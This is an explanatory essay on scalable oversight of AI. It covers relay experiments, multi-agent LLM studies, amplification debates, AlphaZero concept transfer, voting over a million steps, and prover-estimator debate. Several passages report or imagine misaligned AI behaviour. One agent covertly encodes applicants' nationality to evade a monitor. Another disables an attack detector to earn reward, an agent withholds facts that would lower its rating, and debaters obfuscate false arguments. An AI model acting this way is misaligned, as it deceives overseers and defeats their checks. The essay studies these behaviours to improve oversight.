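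According to Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018), the software forced players to split up the work only through the time limit. The chain had wide interfaces, since players saw the original problem and everything that others had left behind, but they had very little time to read it.

Before anyone had played, Shah considered a puzzle that asks for the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to form exactly five cubes. He guessed that solving it in ten-minute turns would take at least fifty times as long and might need 1,500 players. He thought a 45-minute problem would be much more manageable.

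In total, 103 programmers volunteered, started 40 problems and solved four. This result is less disastrous than it sounds, because the relays were short. Together they amounted to 48 hours of work, or 288 turns, an average of about seven turns, or 72 minutes, per problem. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem alone. Only 25 of the problems had more than five players, and many relays stopped before a single programmer would have been sure to finish.

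The longest relay is better evidence of a difficulty with splitting. On a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers, 41 players made substantial progress, but one line of code that gave the first digit of a number the wrong starting value remained at the end. Together the players spent nearly seven hours, but finding the mistake required understanding both the mathematics and a complicated program, and nobody could do that in ten minutes.

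One player later described spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document. That player made the most progress when there was a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Someone can write that test without knowing the rest of the problem, and the next player can use it without knowing how it works. A mistake in the connection between the mathematics and the code can't be separated from the rest of the problem in this way.

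In Simon's example, two watchmakers build watches with 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them with phone calls. Tempus has to start again after each interruption, while Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts. If there is a 1% chance of interruption each time they add a part, Tempus finishes a watch in about one of every 23,000 attempts, while Hora finishes a subassembly in about 90% of attempts. A relay player with ten minutes is in Tempus's position unless the previous player has left a finished piece.

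Players began to work more like Hora. They labelled their notes so others would know what to skip, and some spent their turns tidying documents and writing out next steps. Goldhaber concluded that it helps to decide first what each part of the work should return to whoever requested it.

Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relays with inexperienced players are probably less efficient for this kind of problem. They hadn't rigorously compared the relays with people working alone, and experienced players might have developed better strategies. The players also had to solve problems, whereas an amplified overseer has to judge proposed solutions. A tree given Arthur's finished code might still miss the wrong line, but it could divide the program into parts and assign a node to each connection between them.

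### Teams of language models

Language models allow much larger comparisons. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations across six benchmarks. They gave both the same tools and a similar total amount of computation, so each team member had less computation than an agent working alone.

They tested four kinds of team. In a centralised team, the closest to a decomposition tree, one agent hands out subtasks and combines the results. In a decentralised team, all the agents talk to each other. A hybrid team has a coordinator and some direct conversation. In an independent team, the agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. The last column of the table shows the relative change in success rate from using a team, as a range from the worst kind of team to the best.

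| Benchmark | Kind of task | One agent's success rate | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% to +9.2% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +5.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Tasks on a command line | 34.4% | −19.2% to +1.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% to −2.1% |
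| PlanCraft | Making objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% to −39.1% |

The average change across all of them was −0.3%, but the results for finance and Minecraft differed greatly. In the finance tasks, one agent could read news about regulation, another could read company filings, and a third could study the effects on operations. The coordinator then combined their findings. The centralised team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%.

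In PlanCraft, a single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe and moving six blocks into place. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third agent's work was necessary, since looking up a recipe is instantaneous and all the agents could already see the inventory. The team used much of its budget on messages.

Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast to how well the tasks split up. They also found that teams generally help less once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. That could account for part of PlanCraft's loss, because its single agents succeeded 56.8% of the time. But single agents did even better on Workbench, where teams made little difference, and they did badly on Terminal-Bench, where teams didn't help much either. The need to work in order explains PlanCraft's loss more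 convincingly, although six benchmarks are few for testing this. The researchers' formula for predicting performance explained 51% of the variation in held-out results when it covered four benchmarks, but only 37% when it covered all six.

The differences between teams on PlanCraft fit the idea that the interface was too narrow. Independent agents had a success rate 70.0% lower than the single agent's, and centralised teams had one 50.3% lower. The drop was smaller for decentralised and hybrid teams, whose members could talk to each other directly, at 41.5% and 39.1%. More communication reduced the loss, but splitting the task still gave worse results than using a single agent.

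Coordination can also take a lot of processing when the work can be split. In the web-development tasks of *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), adding agents reduced the amount of text each one had to process until there were about eight, after which the amount per agent rose again.

Other researchers have tried to explain when splitting helps. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use a result called the data processing inequality. If $C$ is everything a helper has read, $M$ is the message it writes from $C$, and $Y$ is the right answer to the main question, then

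$$I(Y;M)\le I(Y;C)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the pages behind it. On questions that required several linked facts, a single agent did at least as well as a team when both had the same budget for reasoning.

The inequality doesn't show that one reader will always do better, because a reader may fail to use the information in a long document. According to *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026), a short message helps if it removes more distraction than useful information, and the benefit shrinks for stronger models, which can already find what they need in a long text. If that continues, models will gain less from having others summarise documents for them as they improve.

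These comparisons hold the budget fixed, so they measure whether splitting is efficient. Hugh might gladly use a hundred times as much computation if it let him recognise Plan Q. A tree may also do something that no single agent can do at all. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a case in which researchers split a task into a million single steps and completed it without an error, far beyond what a single agent had managed. But the researchers knew where to split that task.

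## Patterns learned from experience that the overseer cannot reconstruct

A strategy can be good because of a pattern in past experience that nobody can explain. In the examples so far, somebody could find the reason a plan was good. The hospital wanted its bread baked at night, and a helper with the right two facts could see why that mattered.

Suppose Arthur has learned from the records of 4,000 bakeries and proposes Plan S, which is Plan P moved to an address beside a shoe repairer. The rent there is £100 a month higher and everything else looks the same, so Hugh forecasts £4,900 a month and prefers the £5,000 of Plan P. In the records, bakeries beside shoe repairers earn £800 a month more than similar bakeries elsewhere, and Plan S would in fact earn £5,700. Neither Arthur nor anyone else knows why. No matter how Hugh divides the plan among his helpers, none of them will find the reason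 on the page they read.

### Action X and action Y

Christiano and Wei Dai argued about such cases in an online discussion. Wei Dai asked why an overseer couldn't simply give a low rating to any action he didn't understand. This would limit the agent to the overseer's level for a while, but amplification could raise that level later.

Christiano considered an action X that has good results in practice, for reasons that are hard to discover. He thought human intelligence might depend heavily on regularities like this. An overseer who approves only actions he understands will never approve X. If the reasons are complicated, amplification may not uncover them until the agent is much more capable. By then there will be a more sophisticated action Y, which works for reasons that only a still more capable agent could understand.

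For example, a tree of better Arthurs might work out next year that people drop off their shoes on the way to work and buy a roll while they wait. Hugh can then approve Plan S. But by then the better Arthur may have found a pattern in street layouts, weather and school terms that its own tree can't explain. The approval ceiling rises every year but stays below what the agent could do. A rival who rewards his agent for profit benefits from both patterns. In an interview, Christiano described an AI that wants to build a particle accelerator a certain way and justifies it with an argument from physics that its owners can't understand. They can approve the plan and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up many things the AI could do.

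Wei Dai replied that the overseer doesn't need a reason for X if he can see that it has worked. The agent could just explain that X is empirically good and that the overseer should look for himself. Dai guessed that the overseer's real handicap was memory, because the agent has been trained on every past example while the overseer starts afresh with each action. If so, giving the overseer access to the training data might fix the problem.

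This works well for Plan S, because averages are easy to split up. Two hundred helpers can take twenty bakeries each and report the number and total profit of the shops beside a shoe repairer, and the same for the rest. If 100 of the shops are beside one, and profits typically vary by £3,000, luck would shift the average of those 100 by about £300. A difference of £800 is therefore probably not luck, unless Arthur found it by comparing many kinds of neighbour. If he compared 1,000, about four would look this good by chance. Hugh should ask for a test on records that Arthur hasn't seen.

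Christiano answered that if an overseer accepts "well it worked, didn't it?", the agent may again know something he doesn't, including why an action that looked good wasn't. Suppose landlords near shoe repairers tend to double the rent after two years. Most bakeries there have closed, and the survivors are exceptionally good, but the records cover only bakeries that are still open. Arthur may have learned this from closure notices elsewhere in its training data, while Hugh sees only the table of profits. Hugh would rate Plan S lower if he knew, so approval training gives Arthur no reason to tell him. Giving Hugh access to all the data might not help, since he may not learn as much from it as Arthur did.

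Christiano gave the example of an agent that earns a reward whenever its owner concludes that nobody has attacked his computer. The agent may learn to disable whatever would have revealed an attack. Wei Dai objected that a person could make this mistake without any agent. The person might try several changes to his network, find one that stops his detector from noticing attacks, and make more changes like it because it seems to work.

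The objection is right, but the amount of searching matters. Suppose one change in a million blinds the detector. A person who tries ten changes has a one in 100,000 chance of finding one, while an agent that tries ten million will find about ten. Christiano had already said that really powerful searches are scary even when the overseer runs them himself.

He also accepted that reasoning of the form "stuff like X has had good consequences in the past" is too important to leave out. An overseer who relies on it takes on these risks even if he never waits to see how the present action turns out, but an overseer who avoids such reasoning gets a less capable agent.

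### The values at AlphaZero's leaves

When AlphaZero plays chess, learned patterns enter its search tree through a neural network. The network takes a position and produces a list of promising moves, each with a probability, and an estimate of who will win. The search tries the promising moves, then the promising replies, and so on. At the leaves of the tree, where the search stops, it uses the network's estimates and works back from them to choose a move.

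The search is an amplified judge, since it consults the network many times and chooses better than the network would alone. During training, the network learns from the search and from the result of each game by reducing

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a$$

Here $z$ is the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and $v$ is the network's estimate of it. $\pi_a$ is the share of the search spent on move $a$, and $p_a$ is the network's probability for that move. The first term is outcome feedback. The second is distillation, because the network learns to choose in a single pass the moves that the search chose slowly. Iterated amplification has a counterpart only to the second term.

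A version of AlphaZero trained only on approval would need a different source of scores for the positions at the leaves of its search tree. A human expert could supply them, for instance by counting pieces and judging how safe each king is. Early chess engines worked much like this. According to *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), those engines were built on human knowledge and got their superhuman strength from computing power. So a large enough search can play better than any human even when it scores the leaves with ordinary human judgments.

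Errors in the leaf values still affect that tree's results. Suppose a sacrifice pays off after thirty moves and the search covers ten. If the expert thinks the position after ten moves is bad, the search will not select the sacrifice. Training a network on the search's results and searching again with it extends the tree's reach, but only if the network preserves the high values of later positions as they are passed back to earlier ones.

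Chess offers another option because its rules determine who has won. A judge could in principle work backwards from finished games and never need an expert's opinion. AlphaZero's self-play does something similar more quickly. It requires no real pieces to be moved, so it is closer to calculation than to experience of the world. Hugh has no such rules for playing out ten years of a bakery, so his tree has to get its leaf values from people's opinions or the records of real shops.

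A human expert could have supplied at least part of what AlphaZero learned from the results of its games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's internal representations, although it was trained without human games.

### Ramanujan's continued fraction

Mathematics has a well-known human example of knowledge that others can't reconstruct. Srinivasa Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, often with no better account of where they came from than that they had come to him. Alex Zhu used him to question the power of HCH, the unlimited tree, in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*

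Zhu retells a story in which Ramanujan was given a puzzle. A street has $n$ houses, numbered in order from 1, where $n is between 50 and 500. The numbers of the houses before house $x$ add up to the same total as the numbers of the houses after it, and the task is to find $n$ and $x$. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction, a kind of nested fraction, that solved the whole class of such problems. He said that he knew the answer was a continued fraction when he heard the puzzle, and that when he asked himself which one, the answer came to his mind.

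Checking an answer to the puzzle is easy. The two sums are equal when

$$x^2=\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

and for $n=288$ and $x=204$ both sides are 41,616. A tree doesn't need any insight to find this pair. It can give each of 451 helpers one value of $n$ and ask whether the right-hand side is a perfect square. But those helpers would not discover that a single continued fraction produces every solution for streets of any length.

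Zhu accepted that explicit, step-by-step reasoning is enough to verify Ramanujan's results, since later mathematicians have proved nearly all of them. He doubted that it could reproduce the intuitions behind them, because as far as he knew no later mathematician had reasoned the way Ramanujan did.

Checking Arthur's work may be enough to avoid the approval ceiling. If Arthur has Ramanujan's gift and submits a formula with a proof, Hugh's tree can check the proof line by line and approve it without knowing how anyone thought of the formula. But Ramanujan's results often came without proofs, and some took others decades to understand. Finding a missing proof is much harder for the tree than checking one. If Arthur proposes spending two years on a strange family of functions on a hunch, there is nothing to prove, and Hugh has the same problem he had with action X.

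Rafael Harth argued in *Intuition* that nearly all thinking has hidden steps, and that Ramanujan is an extreme case of this. Most people can't see how their brain gets from "8 × 5" to "40", or how it works out where a ball will land. Harth argued that people speak of intuition only when they can't explain the result afterwards. He calls the hidden steps "primitives". A chess master, for example, has primitives that estimate how promising a position is.

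A tree can't break a primitive into smaller tasks, so it has to use the primitives its people already have or help them develop new ones. Harth thinks people usually develop new primitives through talent and long experience, which may take thousands of hours. Hugh could put experts in his tree, but they couldn't add much to their expertise in fifteen minutes.

Distillation weakens this objection. When a model learns to immediately give answers that a tree took hours to produce, it gains a new primitive and can work inside the next tree. In the permutation task, the model learned this way to answer questions far beyond its teacher's ability. But distillation compresses reasoning that some tree has already done. The pattern in Plan S comes from 4,000 bakeries, and reasoning alone would not have produced it.

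### Knowing everything the agent knows

Zhu asked HCH to match Ramanujan's intuitions as well as check his results, because an overseer who wants to rule out a hidden problem with a plan needs to know everything the agent knows about the plan. Christiano called this condition ascription universality and tried to define it.

The definition starts by comparing a tree $T$ with the agent's network $C$, which the tree may inspect. A network doesn't come with a list of its beliefs, so an observer has to ascribe them, for example by concluding from a chess program's moves that it takes the black king to be weak. For a question with the answer $X$, let $T(X)$ be the tree's estimate and $C(X)$ the estimate that the observer ascribes to the network. Roughly, the tree "epistemically dominates" the network if, for every question and every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs,

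$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid T(X),C(X)]\approx\mathbb{E}[X\mid T(X)]$$

Someone who already has the tree's estimate would then learn nothing more from the network's estimate. HCH is ascription universal if it dominates every computation up to a size that depends on HCH's budget.

Suppose the tree estimates that Plan S will earn £4,900, while Arthur's network implicitly predicts £5,700. If Hugh would raise his forecast on learning this, the tree doesn't dominate Arthur. The tree can dominate Arthur without matching his estimate, though. If it has traced the £5,700 to records that leave out the closed shops, it can keep its own estimate, and Hugh has no reason to change his forecast. If the tree had found no such flaw, and understood the evidence as well as Arthur does, it would also have estimated £5,700, and Arthur would have submitted Plan S. Universality would therefore remove the ceiling for patterns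 learned from data and deal with the hidden flaws that worried Christiano.

Christiano hoped that the extra computation would be small. He assumed that HCH with a budget of $kN$, for some modest $k$, would dominate any computation that HCH could simulate with a budget of $N$. Wei Dai questioned this in reply to Zhu. He guessed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer a Ramanujan-like theorem prover, work out why it succeeds, and then reason in the same way. This might take a new theory of how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical claims, and the computation required could grow much faster than $N$. If $N$ is a million steps and $k$ is 10, Christiano's assumption allows ten million steps, but HCH would need a trillion if the computation grew with the square of $N$.

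Another participant suggested a weaker version, in which the tree rejects any computation it can't understand within $kN$ steps. This is computationally feasible and fairly safe, but it would also reject Ramanujan, which brings back the ceiling.

Wei Dai also found the strong version odd. If the overseer understands everything the model is doing, and training changes the model in small steps, then the overseer is in effect writing a program very slowly and might do better to write it directly. Machine learning is appealing largely because it finds things nobody knew how to write down, but universality requires somebody to understand those things anyway.

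### Notes that a person could learn from

Christiano also proposed "learning the prior", which aims to get answers like those a human would give after learning from all the data the model has learned from. Barnes explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*.

If Hugh had only thirty bakery records, he wouldn't need Arthur for this. He could read them, draw his own lessons and forecast the profit of each new plan. If there were too many new plans to go through, he could forecast a random sample and train a model to predict his forecasts for the rest. The model would only be extending Hugh's judgments to similar plans, and those judgments would still be based on lessons he drew himself.

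With 4,000 long records, Hugh can't read the data, so a machine has to search for the lessons:

1. The machine proposes a set of notes, $z$, about what makes bakeries succeed.
2. Hugh judges how plausible the notes are before he sees any data. This is their prior probability, $P_H(z)$.
3. Hugh uses the notes to predict past results. For a bakery with description $x$ and result $y$, he gives the true result a probability of $P_H(y\mid x,z)$.
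4. The machine looks for the notes that do best on both counts together, while another model learns to predict Hugh's judgments so that he doesn't have to make them all himself.
5. Hugh uses the winning notes to forecast new plans, and a model learns to predict those forecasts.

The notes that win are

$$z^*=\arg\max_z\Big(\log P_H(z)+\sum_{(x,y)}\log P_H(y\mid x,z)\Big)$$

with the sum running over all the past records.

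Suppose 100 records show whether a bakery made a profit, and without notes Hugh would give each true answer a probability of 50%. With a note about which neighbours bring in customers, he gives each true answer 60%, which makes the data $1.2^{100}$, or about 83 million, times as probable. Even if Hugh gives the note a prior probability of only 1%, it still beats having no note by a factor of about 830,000. A note about landlords' birthdays might fit slightly better, at 62% per record, which makes the data about 2.2 billion times as probable as with no note. But if Hugh gives that note a prior probability of one in a trillion, it loses to having no note.

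A network trained directly on the records might well have preferred the birthdays. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes Christiano's view that neural networks use the "wrong universal prior, one that fails to really capture our beliefs". They learn a fit that is simple for a network, and that fit may fail on new cases in ways a person would have expected.

The method lets an overseer use patterns he could never have extracted himself, if someone can write them down in a form he can use. Notes on everything a large model has learned would be far too long to read. Christiano proposed replacing the notes with a model that answers questions about what they would contain, and using amplification or debate to help people judge the answers. This brings back the decomposition tree and its difficulties with interfaces.

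Hugh may also be able to use notes that he can't understand. Suppose the notes are a table of 10,000 small effects on a bakery's profit. Hugh's helpers can add up twenty entries each, and the tree will reproduce Arthur's forecast exactly. But Hugh may have no idea why the effects are the sizes they are, and if he has to judge the table before seeing how well it predicts, he has little basis for doing so. If he trusts it because it predicts well, he is relying on a track record again. Barnes describes imitative generalisation as "more of a research proposal than an algorithm" because of its serious open questions.

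### Lessons for four world champions

Another way to raise the ceiling is to teach the overseer what the agent has learned. Schut and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero and four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

They first looked for concepts inside AlphaZero that explained its plans. For a given position, they compared the line of play its search chose with an inferior line. They looked for a direction in the network's internal activity that scored higher at every step of the chosen line. Each such direction was a candidate concept, and the positions where it applied could serve as puzzles.

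Most candidates were useless for teaching. The researchers took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of a concept's puzzles, trained it on some of those puzzles, and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also dropped candidates that patterns from human games could explain as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games, which removed 27.1% of those left. About 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates survived.

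Each grandmaster then solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and solved new puzzles on the same three or four concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. They found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. All four improved, the most improved from 0 to 5 out of 12 and the least improved from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Of the 13 concepts, results got better on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

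In one puzzle, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have moved it directly. The pawn's new position exposes the black king, so the detour that looks like a wasted turn makes a later queen sacrifice work. With the pawn on its old square, White would be losing. The grandmaster missed the idea but could follow it once he saw the whole line, much as Hugh could approve Plan Q if somebody showed him the oven and the hospital's hours together.

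The experiment was small and had no comparison group that studied other positions in between. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have partly primed the players to look for strange moves. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small for such mixed results. If each concept counts as one observation, the results imply a standard error of at least 0.3, though the gain would still be more than two standard errors above zero.

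The AlphaZero study is good evidence that people can learn some of what a machine has learned from experience, even when no human had thought of it. It provides little evidence of how much they can learn, because the researchers kept only the concepts that were easiest to teach to another network. The pupils were also among the world's best chess players, and they could safely assume that AlphaZero's moves were correct. If Arthur taught Hugh its ideas about bakeries, Hugh would need some other way to know that they were true, because a lesson that taught him to love station cafés would also raise Arthur's ratings.

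### Letting results into the rating

The remaining option is to let the overseer approve what works. The loan experiment of Farquhar and colleagues shows a risk of doing so. The agent was supposed to keep nationality out of its summary of an application, but the researchers had built the data so that nationality pointed to the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. The more reliable pattern was therefore the one the overseer didn't want the agent to use.

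With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to convey an applicant's nationality covertly, because a monitor penalised any mention of it. In one example, a Welsh teacher and an English teacher each had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The agent's summary for the Welsh applicant described her debt-to-income ratio as very low, while its summary for the English applicant warned that the extremely low margin needed careful consideration. The monitor penalised almost nothing in either kind of summary. The researchers revealed the hidden signal by swapping the nationality on applications and changing nothing else, which made the agent's score fall sharply.

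Under MONA, swapping nationalities in the same test made no difference when a language model rated the summary without seeing a decision, but nationality affected the decisions again when the rating came from a frozen copy's decision. The agent had no incentive to cooperate with its future self, but it could still cooperate with the frozen copy.

A rating that rewards whatever works would let Hugh benefit from the shoe repairer and, for the same reason, let the agent benefit from nationality. In both cases the pattern is real and the results are good, but the overseer doesn't know what produced those results.

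Hugh can limit the damage by choosing which results to admit. Farquhar and colleagues rule out ratings that depend on the observed consequences of the agent's own action, but they don't stop the overseer from knowing some history. Records that other bakers made before Arthur existed can inform Hugh's forecast of Plan S, and Arthur can't gain by tampering with next year's accounts. Old records can still contain patterns Hugh wouldn't want to use, though, and Arthur can choose which records to show him. Hugh can test for an unwanted pattern as the researchers did, by changing one detail of a plan and seeing whether Arthur's forecast changes, but he has to suspect that detail first.

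## Errors spread across many small checks

A tree can give a bad rating even when Hugh has split the question well and every helper is good at the job. Suppose a plan depends on 100 facts, one helper checks each fact, and each helper is right 99% of the time. The chance that all 100 checks are right is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. With 1,000 facts, it is about 0.004%.

Some mistakes do little harm. If a helper gets the wages wrong by £100, the forecast is wrong by £100, and another helper's mistake may cancel it. But some plans fail if any one part fails, so every report of a flaw matters. If Hugh rejects a plan as soon as one helper reports a flaw, he rejects 63% of flawless plans. If he waits for two reports, he rejects only 26% of them, but accepts about 37% of plans with exactly one flaw.

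### Asking several copies

Hugh can put each question to three copies of Arthur and take the majority answer. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the chance of getting all 100 answers right rises from 37% to 97%. With five copies, that chance is 99.9%.

It matters that the copies vote on each small question. If Hugh instead ran the whole tree three times, he would use the same 300 answers, but the chance that at least two runs were free of mistakes would be only 30%.

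Voting can't correct a mistake that all the voters share. This happened with human raters, and copies of one model are especially likely to share mistakes. If every copy gets the same one question in 1,000 wrong, the chance of getting 100 questions all right is at most about 90%, however many copies vote. With a million questions, at least one answer in the tree is practically certain to be wrong.

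### A million moves

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested voting on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $D$ disks takes $2^D-1$ moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. In earlier experiments, language models that had to write out the whole solution did well with up to five or six disks, and then their success rate fell to zero.

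Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. Each call received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returned the next move and the resulting position, and both became inputs to the next call.

For each move, they collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. Suppose each answer is right with probability $p$, and that all the wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case. If the winner needs a lead of $k$ votes, the right answer wins with probability

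$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

With $p=0.999$ and a lead of two, the vote goes wrong about once in a million moves, so the chance of solving the whole puzzle is about 35%. Increasing the lead to three reduces the error rate to about one in a billion moves and raises the chance to 99.9%. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a longer puzzle needs only slightly more votes per move.

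More moves per call would have cost far more, because two answers count as the same vote only if they agree on every move. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, a usable vote costs 2.7 times as much per move with 100 moves per call as with one, and about 23,000 times as much with 1,000.

The system solved the puzzle without error, using at least three calls per move, or more than three million in total. Meyerson and colleagues had first estimated the total cost with several models. One model's output was priced lower and another made fewer mistakes, but GPT-4.1 mini was the cheapest commercial model for the whole job by thousands of dollars.

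The copies shared some mistakes. If their errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. The real number was much higher when the researchers accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Such answers often came from a model whose reasoning had gone wrong, so the researchers discarded every answer that had the wrong format or ran past 750 tokens (word fragments). This removed some of the shared mistakes, although one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

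This is strong evidence that a long chain of small steps need not break down. But Meyerson and colleagues deliberately tested only whether models could carry out a plan. Every prompt included the strategy, it was obvious where to split the task, and the model could work out the right move in each call from the current position. Nobody had to judge whether the strategy was good. The researchers also report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where the models proposed ways to split the problem and voted on them.

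Meyerson and colleagues say that their method requires that the right answer be likely at each step and that no wrong answer be more likely. Plan Q may not meet this condition. If only 30% of Hugh's helpers would notice that the oven and the contract belong together, a vote with a lead of three gives the right answer just 7% of the time, so Hugh would do better to ask one helper.

### Flaws that nobody can find

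Debate relies on the honest debater finding the false step in the other side's argument, which is not always possible. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described experiments in which people debated physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could say where. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

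Suppose Arthur wants to argue that the station café would earn more than the second shop, which is false. It makes two claims:

- Office workers would buy breakfast at the café.
- If they would, the café would earn more than the shop.

At least one of these must be false, but if nobody knows whether the office workers would come, nobody knows which one to attack. Arthur can then defend each claim with two more of the same kind, and repeat this every round. Barnes and Christiano give a version in formal logic in which exactly one claim is false after every round, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and each looks 99.9% likely to be true.

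If Hugh's helpers check 50 of these claims at random, they have about a 5% chance of finding the false one. Suppose half of the long arguments that reach Hugh contain one false claim like this and the other half are sound. If 50 checks turn up no false claim, the chance that he is looking at a bad argument falls only from 50% to 49%.

Hugh can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote two honest arguments about physics problems, and each had about 30 nodes before they had expanded half of it. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on one small claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

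Sometimes the honest debater can explain why the other side's argument shouldn't be trusted. For example, a quick test shows that a certain 617-digit number is not prime, although nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no prime factor below some number $X$ and none above it. The honest debater can't say which claim is false without factoring the number, but he can explain that factoring is very hard, so failing to find a factor proves little. But in the physics debates, an expert might suspect an argument only because that approach tends to get messy, and a judge without the same experience has no reason to believe him.

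A decomposition tree has the same problem if a split includes questions that the model can't answer. A reply under Barnes and Christiano's post explained that it may be impossible to tell whether the split was good without unpacking the entire tree.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to check properly or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. This requirement also lowers the theoretical limit of debate. The PSPACE result for debate assumed unlimited computing power. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a class like NP except that the judge can use randomness to check the proof. The debaters must then be able to write out the whole argument.

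In an obfuscated argument, such as the one for the café, every step looks good but the conclusion is false. Plan Q is the reverse, a good plan whose two pages both look bad. If Hugh accepts long arguments whenever a sample of their steps looks right, Arthur can get bad plans approved. If Hugh rejects all long arguments, he loses the good plans that need one, which lowers the approval ceiling again.

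### The prover and the estimator

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which one AI, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how probable the subclaims are, so nobody has to find the flaw.

1. The prover says whether the original claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability for it. The prover earns a small reward that is larger the more the estimator agrees with it.
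2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims. The estimator gives probabilities for them, including how they depend on each other.
3. If these probabilities don't fit the one that the estimator gave for the claim itself, the prover gains if it correctly predicted the direction of the error, and loses if it predicted the opposite.
4. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and the two repeat the process on that subclaim.
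5. At the bottom, a human judges the last subclaim. The prover again gains or loses according to how far the estimator was from the truth and whether it predicted the direction.

Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses.

Suppose Arthur is the prover and defends the café with ten steps, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives the conclusion a probability of 0% and each step 90%, which fits exactly one step being false. Arthur picks a step and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the step is true, and Arthur gains 0.1. Once in ten times it is false, and Arthur loses 0.9. On average it gains

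$$0.9\times0.1-0.1\times0.9=0$$

In ordinary debate, Arthur's opponent would have had to attack one step, and would have lost nine times out of ten.

If all ten steps are true and the estimator gives the same probabilities, Arthur gains 0.1 whichever step it picks. This reward for an honest argument is small because the estimator's error is spread thinly across the steps. The rules therefore give larger rewards in later rounds, with the increase depending on the argument's stability.

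An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. An argument with ten necessary steps has a $\rho$ of 10, because ten 1% risks can add up to 10%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If two-thirds of the studies did, a quarter of those positive findings would have to be wrong to change the majority, so $\rho$ is 4 however many studies there are.

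They prove two things about a debate with $d$ levels. If the argument is $\rho$-stable and the prover answers every subclaim correctly, it earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, whatever the estimator does. And for any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that needs only moderately more computation and limits the prover's average payoff to

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{the prover's original answer is correct})}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta$$

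where $\eta$ can be as small as the designer likes, at the price of a larger estimator. The second result holds even for unstable arguments. If stability fails, the protocol may reject a good argument, but it still doesn't reward a bad one.

Stability also determines how many debates a trainer needs to get a useful signal, which is roughly $\rho^d$. With ten subclaims at each of three levels, that is about 1,000 debates if every step is necessary, which is no better than checking steps at random. If $\rho$ is 4, it is about 64. Each claim also has to be split into only a few subclaims, because the bound on the estimator's computation contains a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims. That factor is 512 for three subclaims but about $10^{18}$ for Hugh's twenty.

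The proof shows only that a good estimator exists. Constructing one by the proof's method requires the right answers, so nobody could do it, and training would have to find the estimator some other way. The first result also requires a prover that can answer every subclaim in its argument, so it gives little help with Plan S, whose merit nobody can explain. The original proof defined stability incorrectly, and a version dated July 2026 corrects the error.

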